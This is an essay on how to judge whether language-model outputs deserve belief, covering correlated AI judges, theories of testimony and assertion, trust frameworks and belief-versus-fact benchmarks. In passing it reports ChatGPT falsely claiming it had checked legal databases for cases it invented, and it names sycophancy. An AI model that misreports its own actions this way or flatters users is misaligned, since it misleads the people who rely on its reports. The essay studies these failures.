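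Newer judges show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

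$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. Here $\bar\rho$ was 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, since the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine somewhat older models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority verdict of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of the supposed errors may be defensible. That could explain part of the gap, though item difficulty accounted for little of it in Kohli's simulations.

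Hossain and colleagues did find judges with different errors. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones was only 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven was worth 3.8 independent votes. But the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because the small models made many more mistakes. Using another kind of program may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of specialised decision models were also correlated with those of language models.

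### What has to be measured

A judge model's record on other models' output doesn't show how well it can check a particular model's claims, because the two may have learned the same mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of the false claims that people invented to test it, but 40% of the false claims that the first model actually makes. Then 90.5% of the claims it accepts from that model will be true, instead of the expected 98.7%. The evaluator should take a random sample of the first model's own claims, check each one against a reference that neither model produced, and count how many of the false ones the judge accepts. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge separately.

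The same rates can correct a published score. An evaluator who used the second judge in the table would find that it accepts 84% of the claims and might report this as the model's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating $s$ and $f$ from a set of answers that people have also graded. If $q$ is the share of claims that the judge accepts, the true accuracy is

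$$\theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.84-0.40}{0.95-0.40}=0.80$$

$f$ is hardest to measure for accurate models, because the measurement needs false claims and these models make few. A hundred claims from a model that is right 80% of the time will include about 20 false ones. If the judge accepts one of the 20, the estimate of $f$ is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the evaluator would have to check about 1,000 claims to find 20 false ones.

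The reference also has to be independent of both models. If a third model wrote it, the evaluation will miss any error that all three share. People can also make the same errors, and Choi and colleagues note that a judge's measured error rates then describe its agreement with the human checkers, not with the truth. Suppose a judge accepts 30 of the 200 false claims, and the checkers wrongly marked 20 of those 30 as true. The evaluator will count 180 false claims, of which the judge accepted 10, and report that the judge accepts 5.6% of false claims when it really accepts 15%.

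## When is a person justified in believing an output?

Evaluators can measure how often a model or a judge is right, but most people who read an output must decide whether to believe it without having seen the results. Philosophers have long studied what justifies believing another person's word, which they call *testimony*, and what justifies believing an instrument's reading. They disagree about whether a language model's output resembles either.

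### Taking someone's word

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) gives the example of a student who tells him they are from Vermont, which he believes without checking. *Reductionists* about testimony hold that his belief is justified only if he has evidence that the student is reliable, not itself based on testimony, and no evidence that the claim is false. His evidence of reliability might be his own observation over the years that people usually know where they come from and rarely lie about it. *Anti-reductionists* hold that testimony is a basic source of justification, so he needs no such evidence and may believe the student unless he has a *defeater*, which is information that takes the justification away. He would have a defeater if, an hour earlier, the student had described growing up in Ohio.

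A reductionist asks for evidence that a chatbot is reliable about the kind of question at hand. An anti-reductionist, who accepts testimony by default unless there is reason to doubt it, has to decide whether that default covers machines. In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) think that people who read an answer without citations probably accept it unless they know of a reason to doubt it. This claim about readers' behavior doesn't show that they are justified in accepting the answer.

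The usual explanations of the default assume that the speaker is a person. On the *assurance view*, the reason to believe the claim is that the student vouches for it. On the *inheritance view*, the student has evidence of where they come from, and telling Magnus passes on the justification it provides. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, draw on Paul Faulkner's theory, in which social norms make honesty likely. A speaker who knows that someone depends on her word has a reason to be truthful, and she risks her reputation if she isn't. Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that testimony makes sense only within human social norms, which generative AI lacks.

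Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the common view that only people can testify. On that view, a testifier must intend to convey something, be responsible for its truth, and be someone the hearer can trust in a way that makes betrayal possible. The third requirement rules out instruments such as a faulty speedometer, which can mislead a driver but can't betray them.

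The inheritance view might apply to language models, since much of their training text records what people had good reason to believe. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) accepts that a model inherits the products of testimony, but argues that this history supports an output only if corrections survive training. It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources or the reasons to doubt their claims. A model might then repeat a medical finding without mentioning that the journal had retracted it.

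Anyone who knows that language models sometimes invent facts has a reason to doubt an unsupported answer, and needs evidence of reliability to outweigh it. Such a reader is in much the same position on either theory, so most readers don't need to settle whether the default covers machines.

### Reading an instrument

In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) reviews three accounts of what justifies believing an instrument. Keith Lehrer requires the user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to answer objections to relying on it. Sosa holds that justification comes from experience, because each correct reading gives the user more reason to rely on the next. On Alan Millar's account, a driver is justified in believing a fuel gauge because the driver recognises what it indicates and the amount of fuel causes the reading. Evidence that the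 gauge is stuck would defeat that justification.

Test results for the relevant kind of question are better evidence of a language model's reliability than a user's own experience, although Sosa's account suggests that people could come to trust a model by using it. A fuel gauge measures the same quantity every time, whereas a model answers many kinds of question. Someone who has received fifty good recipes from a model has learned little about whether it is right about drug doses. A user's experience is also a biased sample, because people notice only the errors they can recognise and count the false answers they believe as successes.

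A chatbot also invites more trust than a gauge does. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point to its use of "I", its ability to handle follow-up questions, and a pause before the answer that can look like thinking. None of these is evidence that the answer is right. When one of the researchers asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when the Mona Lisa was painted, it answered 1802, while Google Search displayed 1503.

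Freiman rejects the instrument model because its accounts assess the user's senses and the device, but not the content of the sentence the user comes to believe. This omission matters because a reader who knows that Leonardo da Vinci died in 1519 can reject the date 1802 without knowing ChatGPT's success rate.

### A third kind of belief

Freiman proposes a separate category of *technology-based beliefs*. These beliefs have a nonhuman source, like beliefs based on instruments, but their content comes in natural language, like testimony. In the later paper, Freiman says that a system delivers *AI-testimony* if its output states a proposition, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and people experience it as similar to human speech.

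The category fits chatbots well and lets philosophers examine what an output claims without treating the machine as a person. But classifying a belief doesn't settle whether it is justified, and the 2023 paper offers no test for that. The requirement that the output seem human doesn't help, since false answers can seem as human as true ones. The last row of the table therefore supplies conditions that would suit the category.

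| The output is treated as | What would justify believing it | What would defeat the belief | What an evaluator should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A person's word, either by default or with evidence that they are competent and honest | Signs of ignorance, error or dishonesty | Whether anyone answers for the claim, and whether accountability reduces errors |
| An instrument reading | A good record on similar questions | A malfunction, an untested type of question or a changed version | Success rates for each type of question |
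| A technology-based belief | A good record, together with whatever supports the particular claim | Evidence against the system or against the claim | Success rates, and how well readers can check single claims |

### Does a chatbot assert anything?

To assert something is to present it as true. Philosophers disagree about when a speaker may do this. The *truth norm* requires the claim to be true, the *warrant norm* requires the speaker to be justified in believing it, and the *knowledge norm* requires the speaker to know it. If these norms apply to a model's answers as they do to a human speaker's, some answers in earlier sections meet one norm but violate another.

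| Answer | Truth norm | Warrant norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery date given without tracking data, which happens to be right | Met | Broken | Broken |
| The time read from a stopped clock, which happens to be right | Met | Met | Broken |
| A wrong span copied from a brochure that is usually accurate | Broken | Met | Broken |

Scoring an output for factual accuracy tests whether it meets the truth norm, and checking its sources and reasoning helps show whether it meets the warrant norm. The knowledge norm also requires testing whether the model was right by luck, for example by rewording the question. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) writes such norms as a table of which sentences a speaker may utter in each situation. A norm can forbid a true sentence because the speaker lacks evidence for it, and a *belief norm*, which permits only what the speaker believes, can allow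 a false one. The paper has different rules for reading aloud and teasing than for assertion, because the speaker isn't presenting the content as their own claim. Likewise, an evaluator shouldn't mark a model down for false sentences in a short story.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the case that chatbots make assertions. Developers train chatbots to be informative. Chatbots' outputs also seem to include different types of speech act, such as questions, warnings and pretence, and chatbots can produce defences, explanations and retractions of earlier statements. The main objections are that chatbots don't understand their outputs, lack beliefs and intentions, can't track what a listener thinks, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

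Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop the last objection. They argue that a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms, which requires three things:

1. Listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can track how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to those judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They compare such chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. The reports don't punish the thermometer, and its readings still aren't assertions.

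Williams and Bayne reply that assertion can develop gradually. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day has some of the abilities that assertion requires but lacks others. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion* and think that chatbots are capable of it too. They reject the idea that a chatbot merely speaks for its owner, as a child might speak for her father when he sends her to buy flour, because in most conversations no person has decided what the chatbot should claim. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects assigning responsibility only to owners, arguing that people can't make sense of their conversations with chatbots without holding the chatbots themselves responsible. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suspect that theories of assertion are modelled too closely on humans and expect that a more abstract notion would fit machines.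 Williams and Bayne point out that the book doesn't supply one.

Readers can leave this dispute open, as the thermometer example shows. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints deserves more confidence than one that doesn't, even though neither can be punished. The threat of sanction matters to a hearer mainly because it makes a human speaker more likely to be right. With a machine, an evaluator can directly measure whether complaints reduce errors. Sanctions still matter for deciding who should compensate a person harmed by a false answer, but that is separate from whether the person was justified in believing it. Evaluators can apply the truth or warrant norm to the output itself, much as *The Polite Liar* does.

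### Knowledge without assertion

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that models lack the intentions their outputs would need to have literal meaning. This is a stronger claim than that chatbots can't assert, and if it is right, a reader has nothing to believe. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) replies that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning under the conventions of a language even if the chatbot means nothing by it. That ordinary meaning is enough for a reader to work out what would make the sentence true.

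In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) considers the reply that a model can transmit knowledge by *quasi-assertion*. On this view, a person can learn from a sentence if an information state reliably caused it, even if that state is not a belief and no one intended to speak. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller give the example of an airport loudspeaker. Passengers seem to get knowledge from an announcement in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it.

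The reply needs the further condition that the information state is correct. An airport computer that still holds yesterday's timetable will reliably announce the wrong gates. Altering a document and asking again, as in the tests for sensitivity, checks only half of what quasi-assertion needs, so an evaluator also has to compare the document with the facts.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studies models' usual denial that they are conscious, an output that may have the wrong cause to justify belief. She found that the standard denial was almost absent from the text used in early training but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later. She argues that a self-report counts as evidence only if it meets conditions on what it refers to and what causes it. If the dialogues alone explain the denial, it is not evidence about the model's inner states, however consistently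 the model produces it.

Almotahari objects to quasi-assertion on the grounds that human assertion depends on cooperation. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and act accordingly. He argues that people owe this respect to anyone who shows it to them. People should apologize for walking away while someone is in mid-sentence, but not for closing a browser tab while a chatbot is answering. He infers that chatbots have no such respect for users, and so can't assert.

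This inference is open to doubt, because a system might reliably serve a user's goals without being something that anyone can wrong, in which case the user would owe it nothing. Almotahari answers that a disposition that created no obligation wouldn't play the same role in conversation. But he allows that language models might transmit knowledge as reliable clocks or animal signals do. His argument is therefore about how knowledge reaches the reader, and even if he is right, a reader might still get knowledge from a reliable model.

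### Checking a chatbot like any other source

Magnus asks how a reader without test results could decide whether to believe a chatbot, and goes through five methods that people use to judge websites and other sources. One of them, which he calls "calibration", is testing a source on questions whose answers the reader already knows. The last column of the table covers systems that search the web and link to the pages they retrieved.

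| Method | Why Magnus thinks it works badly for chatbots | What a retrieved page changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the source's authority | A chatbot has no concern for truth | The reader can assess the page's author or publisher |
| Judge the style | Chatbots write like experts whether or not the content is right | Little, since the answer is still fluent |
| Judge whether the content is plausible | This can expose absurd answers, but a plausible one may be only a guess | The page may show whether its author was stating a fact or speculating |
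| Test it on known answers | Being right on one topic says little about the next | The reader can check the claim itself |
| Consult several sources | Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one | Independent pages add support, but copies of one page don't |

His examples come from early versions of ChatGPT. It could answer questions well about inductive risk, a topic in the philosophy of science, but make mistakes about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. One answer attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although Popper and Lewis are not in its name. In 2023, a court fined two lawyers who had cited cases that ChatGPT invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do.

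The argument about authority would also rule out believing some sources that we can reasonably believe. Magnus says that he believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. The website has no concern for truth either, but it is connected to a record of the stock. He also writes that genuine citation means consulting sources, which on a computer involves a database query. Systems that retrieve pages do this, so his objection to citations generated from memory doesn't apply to them in the same form.

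The last column describes only what a reader *could* do. A link gives no reason to believe a claim if the page doesn't support it, and Onweller and colleagues found that linked pages often don't. Clark and colleagues infer that users rarely check whether a source matches the claim. They cite a 2025 study by Yifan Ding and others in which citations increased people's trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. That result fits their explanation, but a rise in trust doesn't by itself show how many people opened the links.

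Magnus also asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should bother with a chatbot. One answer is that finding a claim can be much harder than checking it. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a boy with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors and got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. She didn't need to be justified in believing the output, because the suggestion only had to be worth taking to a doctor.

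### What readers ask for and what helps them

Clark and colleagues study a different obstacle, which is that people can't easily tell a system what kind of evidence or caution they want. Their Epistemic Alignment framework lists ten problems in delivering knowledge, which the paper discusses in three groups:

- *Epistemic responsibility*: reducing the need for skilled prompting, abstaining at the right times, covering a suitable range of viewpoints, and hedging appropriately.
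- *Epistemic personalization*: recognising that an answer depends on a frame such as the user's culture, resolving ambiguity, adapting to the user, and avoiding *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear).
- *Testimonial reliability*: sending the user to a better tool where one exists, and giving citations that the user can verify.

They represent what a user $u$ wants as a profile with three parts:

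$$E_u=\langle r_u,\,p_u,\,t_u\rangle,\qquad r_u\in[0,1],\quad t_u\in\{0,1\}^n$$

Here $r_u$ is the user's preferred trade-off between error and ignorance. At 0, the user wants as few false claims as possible, and at 1, as much coverage as possible. $p_u$ ranks possible responses but may leave some pairs unranked. $t_u$ lists $n$ features that might help the user decide what to believe, with a 1 for each feature the user wants. The system has a corresponding profile $E_s$, and there is an alignment problem when its distance from the user's profile $E_u$ exceeds an acceptable threshold, $d(E_u,E_s)>\theta$.

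Suppose the possible features are citations, confidence figures and ratings of sources. A user who wants the first two has $t_u=(1,1,0)$. A system that provides only citations has $t_s=(1,0,0)$, so the two vectors differ on one feature. The definition doesn't specify how to combine this mismatch with differences in $r$ and $p$, so an evaluator would have to choose a distance measure before comparing systems.

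"Testimonial reliability" is also a misleading name for $t$, because it records which aids the system provides, not how often its claims are true. If the user asks for citations and the system invents them, the two lists still match perfectly. Clark and colleagues include citation checking among their ten problems and warn against satisfying preferences regardless of the consequences, but the formula accounts for neither point.

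Clark and colleagues' evidence about users comes from 128 sets of custom instructions posted on Reddit. GPT-4o labelled which of the ten problems each set addressed, and two experts checked the labels. About 92% addressed at least one problem and 80% more than one. Some users told the model to drop its disclaimers, others told it to act as the best-qualified expert, and some invented numbered settings for the length of answers. Clark and colleagues consider this strong validation of their framework. It shows that some people care about these problems, but people who post instructions on Reddit aren't typical users, and labelling posts with a fixed list is a poor way to discover problems missing from it. The study also didn't test whether the instructions worked.

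They then compared documents and product features from OpenAI and Anthropic. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published specification of model behaviour referred to all ten problems, and Anthropic's documents covered several. Neither company offered users specific controls for citation standards, expressions of uncertainty or balance between viewpoints. Neither offered a way to confirm that a response had followed the user's preferences. The products have changed since then, so this is evidence about early 2025.

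An evaluator could use the framework to test whether a system does what the user asked. If a user wants as few false claims as possible, the system should abstain more often, and mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Kalai and colleagues found that models didn't become cautious enough when told how errors would be penalised, so a setting for caution might have less effect than users expect. To test for sycophancy, the evaluator could ask the same factual question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user and see whether the answer changes. To test how the system handles ambiguity, the evaluator could ask how to make a secure password, first for an ordinary customer and then for a security professional. The advice should differ, but its factual claims should be true in both cases.

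The more important test for justification is whether a feature helps readers believe true claims and reject false ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are true. Without citations, readers accept 60 true answers and 10 false ones, so 86% of the beliefs they form are true. With citations, they accept 72 true answers and 18 false ones, and the share falls to 80%, the same as if they had believed every answer. If the system also displayed the passage cited for each claim, and readers accepted 72 true answers and 4 false ones, the share would rise to 95%. Yet the version with plain citations would score highest in a survey of trust, because readers accept 90 of its answers, compared with 76 when they can see the passage.

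## How can the criteria be combined into one evaluation?

Most single measures miss something, as a survey of readers' trust does, so an evaluation meant to guide real decisions has to combine several. One recent proposal lists properties that a trustworthy system must demonstrate. Another is to examine a text from twenty angles without labelling it true or false.

### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

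In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research discuss systems that pursue goals, such as finding things out, without sustained human input, and that change the information people rely on. They argue that such a system deserves trust only if it demonstrates competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

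*Competence* means knowing a field, keeping that knowledge current and checking information that comes from elsewhere. A competent system can distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, and explain why experts disagree, for instance because data are missing. When it learns a new fact, it also updates whatever depends on that fact. In the paper's example, a system that learns that the new pope is Leo XIV should update its stored information about the Catholic Church's views on certain issues.

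A claim is *falsifiable*, in the usual sense, if some possible observation could prove it wrong. Marchal and colleagues also want the system to give, on request, its evidence, the tools it used, how it vetted its sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would make its conclusion no longer hold. For example, an answer about when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened might state that the date comes from a single page and would be wrong if that page had misprinted it.

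*Virtuous behaviour* includes avoiding false statements, being honest about the limits of one's knowledge, and looking for evidence against one's own conclusions. An evaluator can judge all of this from what the system does, without deciding whether it has beliefs or motives.

| Requirement | What existing tests cover | What Marchal and colleagues find missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Exam questions in fields such as medicine and law; claim-by-claim fact checks; agreement with retrieved text | Agreed minimum scores for each field; tests of whether knowledge stays current; tests of how well a system judges other systems that supply it with information |
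| Falsifiability | Whether a claim can be traced to a source | Faithful reports of the system's reasoning that people can check, including what would overturn its answer |
| Virtuous behaviour | Truthfulness, and awareness of what the system does not know | Tests of groups of agents, where one may gain by deceiving another or withholding information |

The cue experiments on stated reasoning already partly address the gap under falsifiability. An evaluator could also make one of a system's stated conditions true and check whether the answer changes. For example, if a model's output states that the date it gives depends on one page, changing the date on that page should change the answer.

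The requirements overlap. A false date counts against both a system's competence, because the system got a fact wrong, and its virtue, because it asserted a falsehood. An evaluator who scored each requirement and added up the results would penalise the same error twice.

For subjects in which AI systems come to know more than people, Marchal and colleagues propose judging whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and internally consistent instead of scoring accuracy. Consistency is a weak substitute for accuracy because models often repeat the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Marchal and colleagues also cite 2023 research to support their claim that current agents generally can't correct their own errors without outside feedback. That claim looks out of date, since double-checking made Gemini 3 Pro withhold many of its wrong answers, although withholding an error is easier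 than correcting it.

The framework sets no minimum scores. Marchal and colleagues leave it to experts and the public to decide how much factual error is acceptable in medicine or law. They also acknowledge that the detailed explanations they ask for can backfire, because users may ignore a complex explanation or trust the system more just because it gave one.

### Twenty lenses and no verdict

*The Epistemic Suite* (Kelly, 2025) is motivated by the worry that people accept a text because it sounds well founded. The Suite consists of twenty *lenses*, most of them each designed to detect one way a text can seem better supported than it is. A practitioner pastes the Suite's instructions into a conversation with a language model and asks the model to apply them to a passage. The model returns flags and notes, which the practitioner interprets.

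| Lens | What it looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Laundering Detector | Uncertainty presented as certainty | A medical answer states that a patient "will" have an outcome that is only probable |
| Ground Truth Dissolver | Facts that depend on an unstated choice of data or definition | Crime figures count only reported incidents, and some communities report less |
| Power Signature Mapper | Sources concentrated in a few institutions | Most citations in a review of AI ethics come from researchers with industry ties |
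| Narrative Coherence Calibrator | Explanations that are too neat | A summary gives one chain of cause and effect and no conflicting evidence |
| Simulated Epistemic Error Taxonomy | The type of error | An invented reference, misplaced certainty, or steps that only imitate an analysis |
| Epistemic Triage Protocol | How much analysis the case deserves | Two rounds of analysis have changed nothing, so the practitioner should stop |

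Some of the other lenses restrict the Suite. One, for example, prevents unsolicited criticism of a user's beliefs unless the user has consented.

Suppose a model writes, without a source, "Historians universally agree that the bridge definitely opened in March 1932." The Confidence Laundering Detector could flag "definitely" and the Ground Truth Dissolver could flag "universally agree", even though the date is right. A cautiously worded sentence that cites a respectable source but gives the wrong date might get no flags. The flags are therefore suggestions about where to look, and someone still has to check the date.

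Two assessors would probably agree that a reference is invented, since either can look it up, but they are less likely to agree on whether a story is too neat. The Power Signature Mapper has no numerical threshold, and practitioners choose which lenses to apply, so two careful people could flag the same passage differently. The model is another source of variation, and Kelly warns that a single prompt may lead it to imitate the Suite's vocabulary without finding anything.

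Agreement is easy to measure. *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two assessors apply one lens to 100 passages. Each flags 30, and they agree on 70. If each had flagged 30 at random, they would still have agreed on about 58 ($0.3^2+0.7^2=0.58$). Kappa is therefore only $(0.70-0.58)/(1-0.58)\approx 0.29$, where 1 means perfect agreement.

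Kelly treats disagreement between lenses as information about the passage. That is reasonable when one lens concerns tone and another sources, because a passage can be good in one respect and bad in the other. But if two people apply the *same* lens and disagree, the lens may be vague, in which case its flags depend as much on the assessor as on the text.

### Can models tell a belief from a fact?

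One skill on Marchal and colleagues' list, distinguishing facts from opinions, already has a large test. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and tested 15 models on it. The model must judge whether a statement is true in verification tasks, and whether someone believes it in confirmation tasks. Other tasks concern what one person knows about another's knowledge, as in "James knows that Mary knows".

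A person can believe something false but can't know something false. When a user writes "I believe that X" and asks whether X is true, the answer depends on the facts. If the user instead asks "Do I believe that X?", the answer is yes even if X is false.

Models often get this second question wrong. In the Stanford interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what percentage they, the user, believe is used. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering 10%.

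The 2025 journal version covered 24 models. The figures below come from the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). In that release, "newer" means GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
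| How much less often they acknowledged a false belief than a true one, "I believe that" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction in accuracy for beliefs of others, "Mary believes that" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models made almost no errors on the questions about Mary. A model that couldn't distinguish a belief from a fact should fail for Mary as well as for the user, so the large drop in the third row probably has another cause. The researchers noticed that models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

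Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* lists Claude 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 among these newer models, but all three date from early 2025. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated one task with ten open-weight models, the latest from the Qwen 3.5 family, released in 2026. They did not test closed models, and nobody seems to have published KaBLE results for the leading closed models of 2026.

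Nguyen and Salim used 1,000 statements, half of them false, and varied the verb in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. When users stated their confidence as a percentage, the five largest models did well at every level up to 80%, but at 100% their accuracy on false statements fell by 18% to 48%.

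The researchers suspected that models were answering whether X is true instead of the question they were asked. A language model sorted a sample of the reasoning by strategy, and about 43% of it was mainly fact-checking. On false statements, answers that relied mainly on fact-checking were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table gives accuracy on false statements.

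| How the user expresses the belief | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding a one-sentence instruction removed more than half of the errors in the first row. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm beliefs but confuse the task with fact-checking.

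### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The instruction experiment suggests that a low score on this KaBLE task largely reflects a habit of correcting people, rather than the poor grasp of knowledge and belief that the test's name implies. A developer would treat these as different problems, since fixing the habit may take only a better prompt.

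To interpret a score as intended, researchers have to rule out other ways of getting it. In the confirmation task, the right answer is always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. Forbidding the models to fact-check may have made them more likely to say yes, as well as less confused. Nguyen and Salim checked for a bias towards "yes" when they intervened inside the network to reduce the models' attention to the statement. The intervention clearly helped only Llama 3.1 8B, whose confirmation accuracy on false statements rose from 59% to 71%, while it remained nearly as good at recognising that those statements were false. But they leave questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", where the right answer is "no", to future work.

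A test of social understanding had the same weakness. In a *faux pas* story, someone says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact, and the test asks whether the speaker knew. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* points out that the correct answer was always "no", so a model biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know could get a perfect score without using the story. LLaMA2-70B did get a perfect score, possibly for this reason. The researchers therefore wrote three variants of each new story, one implying that the speaker didn't know, one implying that the speaker did, and one implying neither. A model that always gives the same answer can't do well on all three.

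A valid score should also stay about the same after changes that don't affect the property being tested. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reviews research on the false-belief task, in which a character in a story believes something the reader knows is untrue. Language models respond to changes in what the character believes, but their performance drops sharply after minor changes to the text. Researchers disagree about whether the task measures the same thing in models as in people. Most of the studies that found this sensitivity to minor changes date from 2022 to 2024, so newer models may be steadier, but success on one wording still shouldn't be interpreted as a general ability.

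Scoring rules can matter as much as wording. A model that answers "undeterminable" to every question in a task scores 0% if the evaluator accepts only "no", and 100% if the evaluator also accepts "undeterminable".

Researchers can also compare a score with other evidence about the same property, as Vardi and Sedoc did when they compared their reliance certificate with experts' judgements and human agreement. For KaBLE, researchers could test whether models with low scores respond badly to real users' mistaken beliefs. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, recommends that a system first acknowledge what the user believes and then correct it if necessary. KaBLE's confirmation task allows only the answers "yes", "no" and "undeterminable", so a model can't get credit for doing both.

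### A record for one answer

A combined evaluation has the validity problems of every test in it, which is a good reason to show each test's result separately. Suppose two systems that search the web are asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge turned 90. Output A is "The bridge opened in March 1932, so it turned 90 in 2022", with a link to a page about the bridge that doesn't give the opening date. Output B is "The bridge opened in March 1923, so it turned 90 in 2013", with a link to a page that misprints the year as 1923. Both systems state 90% confidence and have the same record on other questions.

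| Entry | How the evaluator fills it in | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Compares the date with a named reference | 1 | 0 |
| Source support | Looks for the date on the linked page | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning | Checks whether the conclusion follows from the date | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability in the relevant class | Scores 200 questions about when famous structures opened, of which 190 are right | 0.95 | 0.95 |
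| Stability | Rewords the question 20 times and gets the same date 18 times | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stated confidence | Subtracts the gap between 90% and the 95% success rate from 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *Average* | | *0.80* | *0.80* |

The record should also give the reference, the version of the system and the number of tests behind each figure. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for reliability runs from 91% to 97%. The interval for stability is wider, from 70% to 97%, because it rests on only 20 wordings, and that assumes the wordings are a random sample. The confidence entry compares the stated confidence with the system's success rate because one answer is not enough to judge calibration.

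The two outputs have the same average but need different repairs. Output A's date is right, so a reader can keep it after finding a page that gives it. The developer should add a step that checks whether a linked page contains the claim. That step would not catch the problem in Output B, because the page contains the claim. The developer has to correct or exclude the page, or make the system consult a second, independent source. The reader has to discard both years, even though the arithmetic is sound.

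Kelly's taxonomy similarly matches errors with remedies. Frequent invented references suggest that a system needs to retrieve documents, while misplaced certainty may only require changing how it expresses confidence. Developers can't make either decision from an average score of 0.80.

In ordinary use, the evaluator often won't know the true date. If the evaluator leaves out the truth entry and averages the other five, Output A scores 0.76 and Output B scores 0.96, so Output B, the false answer, now looks much better. The remaining entries are evidence about truth, but here the strongest evidence, a page that states the date, is wrong. If the record marks truth as "not checked", the reader can at least see that a high-scoring answer could be false.

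### One score or several?

People who have to choose between systems need a way to rank them. If an evaluator publishes only separate entries, every buyer will weigh them privately, and every vendor can advertise the entry on which its product does best. An evaluator who publishes a formula has to state how much each property counts, and other people can object to the weights.

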